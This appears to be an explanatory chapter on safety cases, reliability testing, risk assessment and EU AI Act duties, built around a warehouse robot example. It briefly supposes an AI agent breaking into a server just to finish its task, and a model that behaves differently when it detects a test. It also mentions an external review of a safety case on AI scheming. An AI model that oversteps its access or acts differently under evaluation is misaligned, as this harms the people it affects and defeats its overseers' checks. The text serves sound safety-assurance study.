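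But a certificate may be weak evidence of how reliable a particular product is. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complain that experts still disagree about what a company can claim after following the practices in IEC 61508, a safety standard for electronic systems. They consider it reasonable to demand stricter practices for more critical software, but see little hard evidence of how much those practices improve reliability.

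Even a perfect record for a development method supports only a modest claim about its next product. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini suppose that n products of a method have all met their reliability target, and that we began with no view on how often the method succeeds. The probability that the next product will succeed is then (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, this is 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance that the next product misses its target. They think this estimate is probably optimistic, since the new product may differ from the old ones.

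### What a clean test run establishes

The most favourable result a test can have is no failures at all, and it's possible to calculate what this establishes. Let p be the probability of a collision in one encounter. If encounters are independent, the probability of getting through n of them without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

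(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, n trials in a row without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the company can therefore claim a failure rate below 3 in 1,000, as in the first two rows of the table. To claim from tests of the whole robot that it has fewer than one collision in 100,000 encounters, the company needs about 300,000 encounters without a collision. One robot with 200 encounters a day would take just over four years to complete them.

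A good system can easily fail such a test. A robot that collides once in 500,000 encounters is five times better than the target, but it still has a 45% chance of at least one collision in 300,000. The company could allow one collision, but the test would then need about 474,000 encounters.

Testing the camera and the sensor separately takes only 2,000 trials, but that is enough only if the two fail independently. Each bound also has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so confidence in both together could be as low as 90%. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a similar hope in software, where separate teams write programs for the same task so that one program can cover for another's faults. Experiments found that this helps, but much less than independence would imply. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails, the other is more likely to fail too. Dust in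 the warehouse could have the same effect on the camera and the sensor.

Very safe machines need even longer tests. In the United States, about one person dies for every 100 million miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that they do at least as well. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the report, gives the exact benchmark as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and dividing 3 by this rate gives 275 million.

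According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to gather enough evidence of safety, and no known fleet was that large at the time. Ten thousand cars could do it in about six weeks, but that would put that many cars of unproven safety on the road. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

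Some targets are even harder to demonstrate by testing. One practitioner interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) works on driver-assistance systems with a target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years of continuous driving by one car. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level, although the standard's guidance includes a warning that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

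Littlewood and Strigini ask how long a system that has worked so far will keep working. They use Bayesian statistics, which starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. For an observer who starts from near ignorance, the probability that a system will survive another s hours after t hours without failure is t/(t + s), so t failure-free hours give about an even chance of surviving another t. Someone who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, and knows nothing else about the system, would first have to watch it run without failing for a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years.

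After 300,000 encounters without a collision, the same formula gives the robot about a 20% chance of hitting somebody during the next year's 73,000 encounters. This is compatible with the 95% bound, which only excludes rates above one collision in 100,000 encounters. At that rate, a collision within the year would be slightly more likely than not.

Strong prior beliefs can reduce the testing needed, but the conclusion then rests mostly on those beliefs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand. This person essentially has to believe that conclusion before the test starts.

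By 2011, faster computers had made it feasible to run far more simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini welcomed this but pointed out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment is trustworthy and judges each result correctly. The limit on how much reliability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available about it, and Littlewood and Strigini rejected the common belief that they had set a fixed one.

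### When the tests differ from use

These calculations assume that the trials are independent, that the system stays the same and that the tests resemble use. All three assumptions are doubtful in the warehouse.

If the robot meets the same twelve workers 300,000 times, the encounters aren't independent. One jacket that confuses the robot could cause repeated misses. If none of the twelve owns such a jacket, the robot's clean record with them is little evidence that it won't miss a new colleague who does.

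The system also changes, because the company retrains the camera model every month. One robot has about 6,000 encounters in that time, which gives a bound of only one collision in 2,000 encounters. Fifty robots could together collect 300,000 encounters in a month, but the company would then replace the model. To count encounters from earlier months, the company needs an argument that the new model is at least as good as the old ones.

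Repairs to ordinary software raise the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that the only way to be confident in a fix seems to be running the program for a long time without seeing a failure from it. Even successful repairs have diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. When one command and control system had failed 40 times in testing, its total test time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, its total test time was 70 times the estimate at that point, so each gain in reliability required proportionally more testing.

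The third assumption fails if the mixture of encounters in the tests differs from the mixture in real use. Suppose encounters in the long aisles make up 4% of the tests but 20% of real use. In the worst case, all collisions happen in those aisles, and the real collision rate is five times the rate in testing.

To see why it can't be worse, let qᵢ be the share of encounters of kind i in testing, rᵢ their share in use, and pᵢ the probability of a collision in one of them. The collision rate in use is

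Σ rᵢpᵢ = Σ (rᵢ/qᵢ) qᵢpᵢ ≤ k Σ qᵢpᵢ

where k is the largest of the ratios rᵢ/qᵢ. The last sum is the collision rate in testing, so a bound of 3/n for testing becomes 3k/n for use. If no kind of encounter is more than five times as common in use as in testing, k is at most five. With k = 5, 300,000 clean encounters support a claim of only one collision in 20,000, and the original claim would need 1.5 million.

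This assumes that every kind of encounter occurs in testing and is as risky there as in use. If the company never tested the robot around children, qᵢ is zero for children and the tests provide no bound for the family day.

*Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (Albertini, Araújo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to reduce the mismatch. Experts in the field identify the kinds of cases that might affect a model and work out how common each is in real use. Testers then draw cases at random in those proportions, which should bring k close to one. This can't help with a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

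Albertini and colleagues also set the minimum acceptable score in advance and compare it with a confidence interval. For example, a model with an average score of 89% and an interval from 87% to 91% hasn't reliably met a requirement of 88%. They calculate the interval by drawing 1,000 new samples from the test results, with repeats allowed. This works well if the results include some failures. But if the test had no collisions, none of the new samples will contain one either, so the interval shrinks to a single point at zero. The 3/n rule is more informative for rare accidents.

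### Inputs that an attacker chooses

None of these bounds limits how often an attacker succeeds. They concern an average over ordinary encounters, and an attacker chooses the encounter.

Suppose the saboteur's printed pattern defeats the proximity sensor as well as the camera model, and that a similar pattern appears by chance in one encounter in a billion. A test of 300,000 encounters would almost certainly miss it. By printing the pattern, the saboteur raises the share of such encounters from one in a billion to all of them, so k is a billion. The bound 3k/n from the formula above is then 10,000, which is useless because no probability can exceed one.

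Evidence about attacks has to come from other sources. If red-teaming finds no weakness, the company has learned only that those testers couldn't find one in the time they had. A mathematical proof can cover every input within stated limits, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that it applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, and the real product may differ from that description. It may be easier to limit the damage, for example by making the robot so slow and light that a collision can't seriously hurt anyone, whatever its camera detects.

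### Confirmation bias and the replies to it

The company that builds the robot usually also writes the safety case, and it wants to sell the robot. The people who write the case also set out to support a conclusion. Both invite confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret information in ways that support what one already believes. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby acknowledge this problem in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which presents their method for building and criticising safety cases. Barrett and colleagues worry that bias could lead developers to test a model's hacking skills on tasks that are unlikely to reveal them, much as the robot's engineers might recruit only volunteers who wear bright vests.

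Independent review is the most obvious remedy. Barrett and colleagues compare it to a trial, in which the opposing biases of the prosecutor and the defence lawyer partly correct each other. They recommend that the team first search its own case for defeaters, then bring in challengers from elsewhere in the company, and finally outsiders. One outside review of a missile defence system found that the system was at risk of launching a missile inadvertently. Someone involved attributed the finding partly to the reviewers' lack of a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

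*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by a team including Stephen Barrett and Bloomfield, describes the team's review of a safety case for a frontier model. Six people spent about four person-months on it and found, among other gaps, that the document never defined the "severe harm" it ruled out. They recommend that reviewers form their own judgements before reading the developer's judgements or discussing the case as a group. They used Bloomfield's own method, so their favourable view of it isn't independent evidence that it works.

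Review can also be shallow. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes manual review as slow and laborious, which may lead reviewers to focus on how a case is presented and neglect its argument. According to *Assurance 2.0*, outside reviewers usually take part only occasionally, mostly towards the end, when a company has presumably already spent most of its money.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want developers to search for defeaters at every stage and to record the search and their answers in the safety case. They also recommend counter-cases, which are arguments that the top claim is false. Someone at the robot company would have to write the best possible argument that the robot will hit people too often, and would probably soon discover the problem with the stopping distance. The search ends when no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. This standard is demanding, and someone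 must still decide which doubts are credible. Bloomfield and Rushby also oppose endless caution, because it produces bloated safety cases and can lead to the rejection of good systems.

Their method also includes measures of how much a piece of evidence contributes. One is the probability of the claim given the evidence minus its probability beforehand. If the engineers were 95% sure that the robot was safe before a test and 96% sure afterwards, the test contributed very little, even though their final confidence was high.

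Another reply is to state how much confidence the whole argument deserves. Barrett and colleagues tried this on a small part of a safety case. That part had seven components, all of which had to be true. To reach 95% confidence overall, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each. If the components are independent, 95% confidence in each would give only about 70% overall. Complete safety cases have many more components, which would raise the requirement, although separate lines of evidence for the same claim could lower it.

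It's also unclear where such numbers should come from. Barrett and colleagues asked 50 copies of a language model, each playing an expert, to estimate how likely various defeaters were to hold. The estimates varied little when they repeated the exercise, but copies of one model can easily share the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. The method did well on 100 general forecasting questions, though judging a safety case is a very different task.

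In a study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative opinion of numerical methods and only one had a positive one. Littlewood and Strigini defend using probabilities. They argue that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone quantifies it, and that it is useful to find out before deployment that there is little reason for confidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby put little weight on the absolute figures and would use them mainly to compare arguments or to decide where more work would help most. This seems the most sensible use. The robot company can't tell whether to be 80% or 90% confident that the camera and the sensor fail independently, but it can see that this sub-claim is much weaker than the one about the authentication code, and that tests in a dusty aisle would be more useful than another thousand trials with people in good light.

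## How a risk assessment is carried out

Before a company can write a safety case, it has to work out what harm its system could do, how likely and how severe each harm would be, and how much risk is acceptable. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard (prEN 18228), gives providers of AI systems a process for this. A committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC wrote it to support the EU's AI Act, building on established product safety methods. The text may still change, as public comments are open until 11 November 2026 according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German edition.

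Under the draft, the provider first sets its criteria for acceptable risk. It then describes the system and its intended purpose, anticipates misuse, identifies hazards, estimates the risk from each and compares the results with the criteria. It tests the system, reduces any risk that is too high, evaluates the remaining risk and monitors the system in use. The provider repeats these steps throughout the system's life, so each monthly retraining of the warehouse robot would be a reason to revisit the assessment.

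NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divides similar work into four functions. Govern concerns how an organisation handles risk in general, Map establishes the context, Measure analyses and monitors the risks, and Manage assigns resources to them by priority, according to *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024). The results go into a risk register, a running list of the risks and the decisions about them. According to a notice on the *Measure* page of the accompanying NIST playbook, NIST is revising version 1.0 of the framework and will update the playbook afterwards.

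*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) criticises frameworks of this kind for describing what an organisation does and not how its system behaves. The criticism is fair, because a company could carry out all four functions conscientiously and still not know how often its camera model misses a kneeling worker.

ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard from 2023, offers guidance on much the same steps. It adapts ISO 31000, a general standard for managing an organisation's risks, to AI. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) draws on both for a method of checking a provider's risk management. But ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can include an organisation's commercial ones, while prEN 18228 covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights and explicitly excludes risks to organisations. The difference matters because insurance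 lowers the robot company's risk of going bankrupt after an accident but does nothing to stop the robot from hitting someone.

### Purpose and foreseeable misuse

In the draft, the intended purpose depends on what the provider tells customers in sales material as well as in the manual. If the robot's manual restricts it to aisles shared with trained staff, but the brochure shows a school class watching it work, the company would have trouble arguing that children fall outside the intended purpose.

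Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use of a system outside its intended purpose that can result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. It can be deliberate or accidental. For example, staff might ride on a robot at the end of a shift, or a supervisor might tape over its proximity sensor. Another firm's scheduling software might send two robots into the same narrow aisle.

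The list should also include the summer family day, since everyone knows it is coming. The draft's definitions, which iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* reproduces, count people under 18 as a vulnerable group. Engineers at their desks are unlikely to think of every such case, but someone who works in the building may already know, for example, that colleagues kneel to cut plastic wrap.

### Three ways to look for hazards

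Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which dates from the 1940s, starts from a system's components. Analysts list them, ask how each one could fail, and trace the effects on the whole machine. They might note that the proximity sensor can stop working, react too slowly or signal an obstacle that isn't there, and that a forklift could pierce the battery's casing and let acid out. FMEA suits hardware because engineers usually know how a brake or a sensor fails and often have failure rates for it.

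Listing failures component by component tends to miss accidents in which every component works. For example, the robot can't stop within its sensor's range in the long aisles, even though its brakes and sensor both work. Analysts also usually consider one failure at a time, so they may list dust on the camera and dust on the sensor in separate rows without noticing that one torn sack can cause both. Learned components are also hard to analyse this way, because a single entry such as "fails to detect a person" covers kneeling workers, unusual jackets, bad light and causes nobody has thought of.

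System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson, examines the commands that control a system. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls what. They then ask how each command could be unsafe. It might be missing when it is needed, or given when it would do harm. It might come too early, too late or in the wrong order, or it might end too soon or last too long. Finally, the analysts look for ways each of these could happen.

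Analysts would ask when the robot's command to brake for a person, or the lack of one, could cause harm. If the camera model doesn't detect a kneeling worker, the command never comes. If the robot carries a tall load, hard braking may throw it onto someone. In the long aisles, a command from the sensor comes too late, which is how analysts would find the problem with the stopping distance. The robot may also release its brakes too soon, when a worker steps behind a rack but is about to step out again. Analysts would ask the same about people's commands, such as when it is unsafe for an engineer to release a retrained model.

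STPA depends heavily on the diagram. If the analysts leave out the contractor who labels the training images, they won't ask what happens when the labels are poor. The method produces no likelihoods, and analysts using it can easily overlook a physical process that no command sets off, such as corrosion in the battery casing.

In threat modelling, analysts can start from an attacker's goals and work backwards. A competitor might want the robot to injure someone so that the customer cancels the contract. The competitor could try to swap the model file, though the authentication code would reveal the change. Another route would be to slip doctored images into the training data through the labelling contractor's account. For each route, the analysts ask what access, skill and money the attacker would need.

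Threat modelling misses accidents, because they serve nobody's goals. It also misses attackers whose goals the analysts didn't imagine. For example, the analysts may not think of an employee who changes a few hundred labels as a joke, or an AI agent that breaks into a server just to finish its task.

The company would be unwise to rely on only one of these methods. FMEA is the most likely to find the leaking battery, STPA to find the problem with the stopping distance, and threat modelling to find the doctored images.

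### Estimating the risk and setting the criteria

The provider estimates the probability and severity of each harm. According to a note in the draft, the probability includes people's exposure to the hazardous situation and their chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the robot, the exposure is its 200 encounters a day. The collision rates given so far ignore the chance that a worker jumps aside, so they are probably too high in this respect.

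Many assessors use a few broad levels instead of exact figures. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, give an example with three levels of likelihood. A harm is "possible", for instance, if it will probably occur a few times in the system's lifetime. Assessors then arrange likelihood and severity in a grid, or risk matrix. The robot company might use this one, whose limits are invented and apply to a single robot:

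| | Unlikely: less than once in ten years | Possible: between once in ten years and once a year | Very likely: more than once a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Serious:** lasting injury, death, or damage above €100,000 | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| **Moderate:** injury that heals, or damage of €1,000 to €100,000 | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| **Negligible:** brief discomfort, or damage below €1,000 | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

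The company should decide which cells of the risk matrix are acceptable before it sees its results. Otherwise, an engineer who finds a serious risk a month before the launch will be under pressure to accept a likelihood of "possible". *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* likewise has assessors set criteria before they consider the measures. prEN 18228 lets providers update their criteria, which is sensible when better technology appears. But if an update turns a failed assessment into a pass, the company should have to explain it in writing.

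The draft requires objective criteria but doesn't set the acceptable level of risk. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, does the same, according to iTeh Standards' *Medical devices*. This makes sense, because one level could hardly suit both a surgical robot and a program that sorts job applications.

The draft standard leaves much of the decision about which risks are acceptable to the provider. It defines acceptable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society", but companies have no list of those values to consult. Two companies could therefore both follow the standard and accept very different risks.

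### Reducing the risk and judging what remains

If a risk is too high, the provider has to reduce it. VDE's *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), from a German technology association that also sells consulting on the subject, ranks inherently safe design first, protective measures second, and information and training for users last. The robot company could begin by moving the battery where a forklift can't reach it, and then add a drip tray. Gloves and a warning in the manual come last because they only help if people remember them.

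The provider has to verify that each measure works, and should check whether it creates a new hazard. Harder braking, for example, stops the robot sooner but makes tall loads more likely to fall off.

The provider then compares the residual risk from each hazard with its criteria, and then judges the overall residual risk of the system. The overall judgement matters because small risks add up. Twenty hazards that each injure someone once in twenty years would together injure about one person a year. VDE explains that if the overall residual risk is acceptable, the provider describes the remaining risks in the instructions for use. If it isn't, the provider may not place the system on the market.

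### The robot's risk table

With invented numbers, the assessment of the robot could look like this:

| Harm | Before | Measures | After | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worker is struck | Very likely (once in 25 days), serious | Lower speed in the long aisles, so that the robot can stop within one metre | Unlikely (once in 17 years), moderate | Miss rates and stopping distance measured; independence of camera and sensor guessed; severity at lower speed guessed |
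| Goods are destroyed | Very likely (once a month), moderate | The robot checks the size of each load before moving | Possible (once in two years), moderate | First likelihood from company records; second guessed after a three-month trial |
| A damaged battery leaks | Possible (once in 5 years, or perhaps once in 50), serious | Battery out of reach of forklifts; drip tray; gloves | Unlikely (once in 50 years, or perhaps once in 5), moderate | All guessed, with the help of a supplier's figures for a different machine |
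| Someone tampers with the retraining data | Possible, serious | Two people approve each batch of images; fewer people can change them; lower speed | Unlikely, moderate | Likelihoods guessed without any data |

The figures for the worker start from the retrained camera model, with its four misses in 10,000 encounters. NIST recommends looking beyond averages for pockets of failure that could be costly, and the long aisles are one. Once the robot can stop within a metre everywhere, a collision requires both a miss and a failure of the sensor, which occurs in one case in 500:

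4/10,000 × 1/500 = 1/1,250,000

At 200 encounters a day, this comes to one collision in about 17 years. Braking distance grows roughly with the square of the speed, so slowing down by about 30% halves both the braking distance and the energy of a collision. The lower speed might also turn lasting injuries into ones that heal, but that is a guess until somebody tests it with a crash dummy.

Only two of the eight likelihoods rest mainly on data about this robot: the collision rate and the rate of destroyed goods before the measures. The trial's three months without an incident suggest that checking the loads helps, because a robot that still destroyed goods once a month would have only about a 5% chance of getting through them. But at four incidents a year the chance would be 37%, so the true likelihood may still be "very likely", which is unacceptable under the matrix.

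prEN 18228 would treat some of these rows differently. It counts damage to property as harm only if this can affect people's health or fundamental rights, so a crushed carton of socks wouldn't qualify, though a crushed carton of medicine might. The company has its own reasons to keep the row, because security in the broad sense covers resources too.

The draft would also require the company to consider the risk to workers' right to privacy, which the table leaves out. The robot's camera films workers all day, which may interfere with that right. Under the draft, interference with a right can count as harm even if it causes no detriment and the person never learns of it.

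After the robot goes into use, the company has to collect, review and act on information. Collisions are too rare to be a useful warning, so the company can count how often the sensor stops the robot for a person the camera missed. At the current miss rate, this happens about 29 times a year, so a clear rise would show up long before the first injury. The plan should state who checks the count and what that person must do if it rises.

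### What goes wrong when assessors multiply scores

Assessors often number the levels in a matrix and multiply them. With scores from one to three, a very likely but moderate risk scores 3 × 2 = 6. In FMEA, analysts traditionally multiply scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. But the levels are ordinal, so they give an order without the distances between levels. "Serious" (3) is worse than "moderate" (2), but not necessarily one and a half times as bad.

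The choice of numbers can decide the ranking. A very likely but negligible risk scores 3 × 1 and an unlikely but serious risk scores 1 × 3, so they seem equal. If the company had given serious harm a score of ten, which is just as reasonable, the serious risk would score more than three times as high as the negligible one.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a matrix can give a higher rating to a smaller risk. This can easily happen with the robot company's limits. Suppose one kind of accident costs €90,000 and happens nine times in ten years, averaging €81,000 a year. It is rated possible and moderate, so it scores four and is acceptable. Another kind costs €1,500 and happens twice a year, averaging €3,000 a year. It is rated very likely and moderate, so it scores six and is unacceptable. The company would have to spend money on the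 second kind of accident, although the first costs 27 times as much a year.

Cox found that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. If frequent accidents tend to be mild and rare ones severe, as is common, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

Broad levels also hide large differences. The robot company's matrix rates one death in eleven years as unlikely and therefore acceptable. If that limit applies to each robot, it would allow four or five deaths a year for a customer with fifty robots. No one would accept this if it were written out, so the company needs a separate, much stricter limit for deaths, and it should state whether each limit applies to one robot or to all of them.

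These arguments are strong, but they apply more to the arithmetic than to discussing likelihood and severity in a group. A matrix can still be useful for initial sorting if the company doesn't multiply the scores and uses real rates and costs wherever it has them. The draft's definition of severity doesn't imply a number.

Even an accurate expected cost doesn't settle how to treat a risk. A certain loss of €100 a year and a one-in-a-million yearly chance of losing €100 million have the same expected cost, but few people would treat them alike. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) makes a related legal argument. The Act defines risk as a "combination" of probability and severity, and the paper concludes that expected risk alone is too narrow a reading of that definition. It interprets the combination as a balancing exercise, in which the risk to fundamental rights must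 be low enough in view of the system's purpose.

### When nobody knows the probability

The likelihoods for the battery and the tampering are made up, because new systems have no accident record and attackers don't strike at a steady rate. These figures look like knowledge only because they are in a table.

The company can at least replace single figures with ranges and see whether its decision changes. If dust blinds the camera and the sensor together in one encounter in 100,000, the robot hits somebody about once in 15 months, not once in 17 years. The likelihood changes from unlikely to possible, but the risk remains acceptable because the injury is moderate. (The robot would just miss the target in its safety case of fewer than one collision in 100,000 encounters, which again shows how coarse the matrix is.)

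For the battery, however, the decision before the measures depends entirely on a guess about how often it leaks, because a leak once in 50 years would be acceptable and a leak once in 5 years would not. The drip tray and the gloves reduce the harm to moderate, which is acceptable under the matrix at either rate. When a likelihood is uncertain, reducing the severity may therefore be more useful than looking for a better estimate.

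Some limits reduce harm without requiring an estimate of how likely its cause is. Suppose the robot shuts down once its sensor has stopped it ten times in one day for people the camera missed. Such stops normally happen less than once in ten days, so false alarms would be very rare. If doctored images have made the camera miss everyone, the robot reaches the limit after about ten encounters, and the chance of a collision by then is about 2%. The limit works whoever the saboteur is, but it fails if the saboteur can also blind the sensor, or if the camera misses only one particular worker, who would rarely trigger ten stops in a day.

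Another response is precaution, which here means treating an unknown risk as high until there is evidence that it isn't. The company could start with one slow robot on the night shift and allow higher speeds only as the evidence improves. Precaution can also cause harm. If the robot replaces forklifts that injure someone every year, a long delay could mean more injuries, so the company should compare the robot with what the warehouse uses now.

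If a company has no basis for estimating even a range, it should say so. NIST asks organisations to document the risks they will not or cannot measure and to justify leaving them unmeasured. Marking such a risk "unknown" rather than "unlikely" helps reviewers see which risks need a closer look.

### Who sets the criteria

The provider decides how much risk is acceptable, but the workers in the aisles bear most of it. The provider also earns money from each robot it sells, so it has a reason to set the limit high. It could follow every step of the process honestly and still accept a rate of broken bones that the workers would reject.

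The usual way to include affected people in a risk assessment is to consult them. The committee behind prEN 18228 defines consultation as seeking views before making a decision, and considers it useful both for defining the criteria and for evaluating risks. If the people affected can't take part, advocacy groups, legal representatives or independent experts can speak for them. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) goes further, calling for meaningful involvement of affected communities throughout a system's life, with opportunities to give feedback and report problems.

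But a company can consult people without needing their consent. The warehouse staff could all object to the speed limit, and the company could note the objection and keep the limit. NIST's playbook calls for consulting affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so the organisation that creates the risk also decides how much consultation it needs. Consultation is still worthwhile, since workers know things about the aisles that engineers don't, and the company would find it awkward to explain after an accident why it had overridden a written objection. Consultation would have more influence if the company had to publish its criteria along with the objections.

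The people who write the standards face the same problem. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has pointed out that CEN and CENELEC must make broader discretionary choices about AI as well as technical ones. A complainant objected to the committee's composition and the lack of public access to its agendas and minutes, and the Ombudsman called these significant issues.

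Workers have some say in the drafting through the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which contributes to it and wants the final standards to reflect workers' needs, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. However, only national standards bodies, not unions, can vote on the drafts. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that a companion draft on quality management drew 1,288 comments and did not get the approval it needed.

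Criteria are even harder to set for risks to fundamental rights. In *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, a post on a standards forum, Prinzie asks how anyone could define an acceptable residual risk to these rights, using the example of a system that wrongly rejects a student from an education programme. She argues that benefits elsewhere typically can't compensate for infringing a right, and that methods for setting limits on acceptable risk are lacking. The one reply recommends combining technical, legal and ethical perspectives but offers no method.

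prEN 18228 has an annex on criteria for such cases. The draft also separates absolute rights, which nobody may limit under any circumstances, from qualified rights, which allow interference under certain conditions. Prinzie's objection is most convincing for absolute rights, where there is nothing to balance. For a qualified right such as privacy, the robot company can ask whether it really needs to film its workers, for example, or whether it could delete each image as soon as the robot has passed.

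## What the law requires before release

Laws differ in how far they let a provider set its own limits on risk. The European Union requires a risk management process but mostly lets the provider judge the result. China sets pass rates for chatbots and similar services. California and New York make the largest developers publish how they handle catastrophic risks.

### The EU's route for a high-risk system

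The EU's AI Act of 2024 places most of its pre-release duties on providers of high-risk systems. Some of these systems have uses that the Act lists as sensitive, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Others are safety components of products that already need an outside check under EU product law. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules and a code of practice. Machines also have their own safety law, which complicates the robot's legal position, so we assume here that its camera model counts as high-risk.

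Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs throughout the product's life. prEN 18228 spells out the main steps, from identifying known and foreseeable risks to judging whether the residual risk is acceptable. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups, so the robot company would have to think about the summer family day.

The provider has to test the system before release, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it defined in advance. For example, the robot company might specify that its camera model must miss fewer than one person in 1,000, with 95% confidence. By the 3/n rule, it would then need about 3,000 staged encounters without a miss. If the model missed someone in the 2,900th encounter, the company couldn't change the target to one in 500 and call the test a success. But it could have chosen one in 500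 at the start, because the Act sets no numbers and requires only that the thresholds suit the intended purpose.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must state the system's accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use. A careful customer might then notice that the robot's figure covers only standing and walking adults. Robustness means coping with errors and faults, including those that arise when the system interacts with people or other systems. The Act mentions backup systems as one way to achieve this, and the robot's proximity sensor is an example. Cybersecurity means resisting attempts by outsiders to change how the system behaves, for instance by tampering with its training data.

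Article 43 then requires a conformity assessment, which is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Who carries it out depends on the system:

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, exams and credit | The provider |
| Listed biometric uses, such as recognising people by their faces from a distance | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
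| AI in products that EU product law already covers | Whoever assesses the product under that law, which often means a notified body |

A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. For a biometric system, it examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation. It can ask for further tests or run its own, and under certain conditions it can get access to the trained model.

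A provider that assesses itself checks its quality management, documentation and development process against the Act. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and, for most listed uses, registers the system in an EU database. No authority has to approve the system first, so a company can usually decide for itself that its software for screening job applicants is ready for release. Authorities can demand the documents later and impose fines.

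### Which harms the Act covers

A broad definition of security includes protection against harm to property, other resources and the environment, but Article 9 names only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It also leaves out risks that the provider can't reasonably reduce through design, development or information for users.

A provider must report serious incidents after release, and the Act's definition of these does include serious harm to property or the environment. The definition, as iTeh Standards reproduces it, also covers death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. The robot company might therefore have to report a fire that destroyed a warehouse at night, even if Article 9 never clearly required it to consider damage to an empty building.

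A lawyer could narrow this gap by citing the right to property in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the Act's opening article, which mentions environmental protection among its aims. But it would be risky to rely on this reading for a crushed pallet or a runaway cloud computing bill. prEN 18228 doesn't close the gap either, since it considers damage to property, the environment and critical infrastructure only where it can affect people.

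### Later dates and unfinished standards

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A system already on the market before the relevant date generally comes under these duties only if its design later changes significantly, so some providers will have a reason to release early.

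The delay gives the standards bodies time to finish. If the European Commission accepts a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, the standard is harmonised, and products that follow it benefit from a presumption that they meet the legal requirements it covers. In mid-2026 the catalogue of iTeh Standards listed none of these three as harmonised:

| Standard | Subject | Stage | Planned publication |
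|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry (public comment) since 7 May 2026 | 30 March 2027 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry since 7 May 2026 | 12 January 2027 |
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Formal vote closed on 11 June 2026 | 4 August 2026 |

If prEN 18228 is published on time, providers of listed systems will have about eight months to apply it before their duties begin. Publication alone doesn't make it a harmonised standard. Providers can comply without harmonised standards, but they then have to show by other means that they meet the Act's general wording. If a standard is missing, providers of biometric systems may also have to use a notified body.

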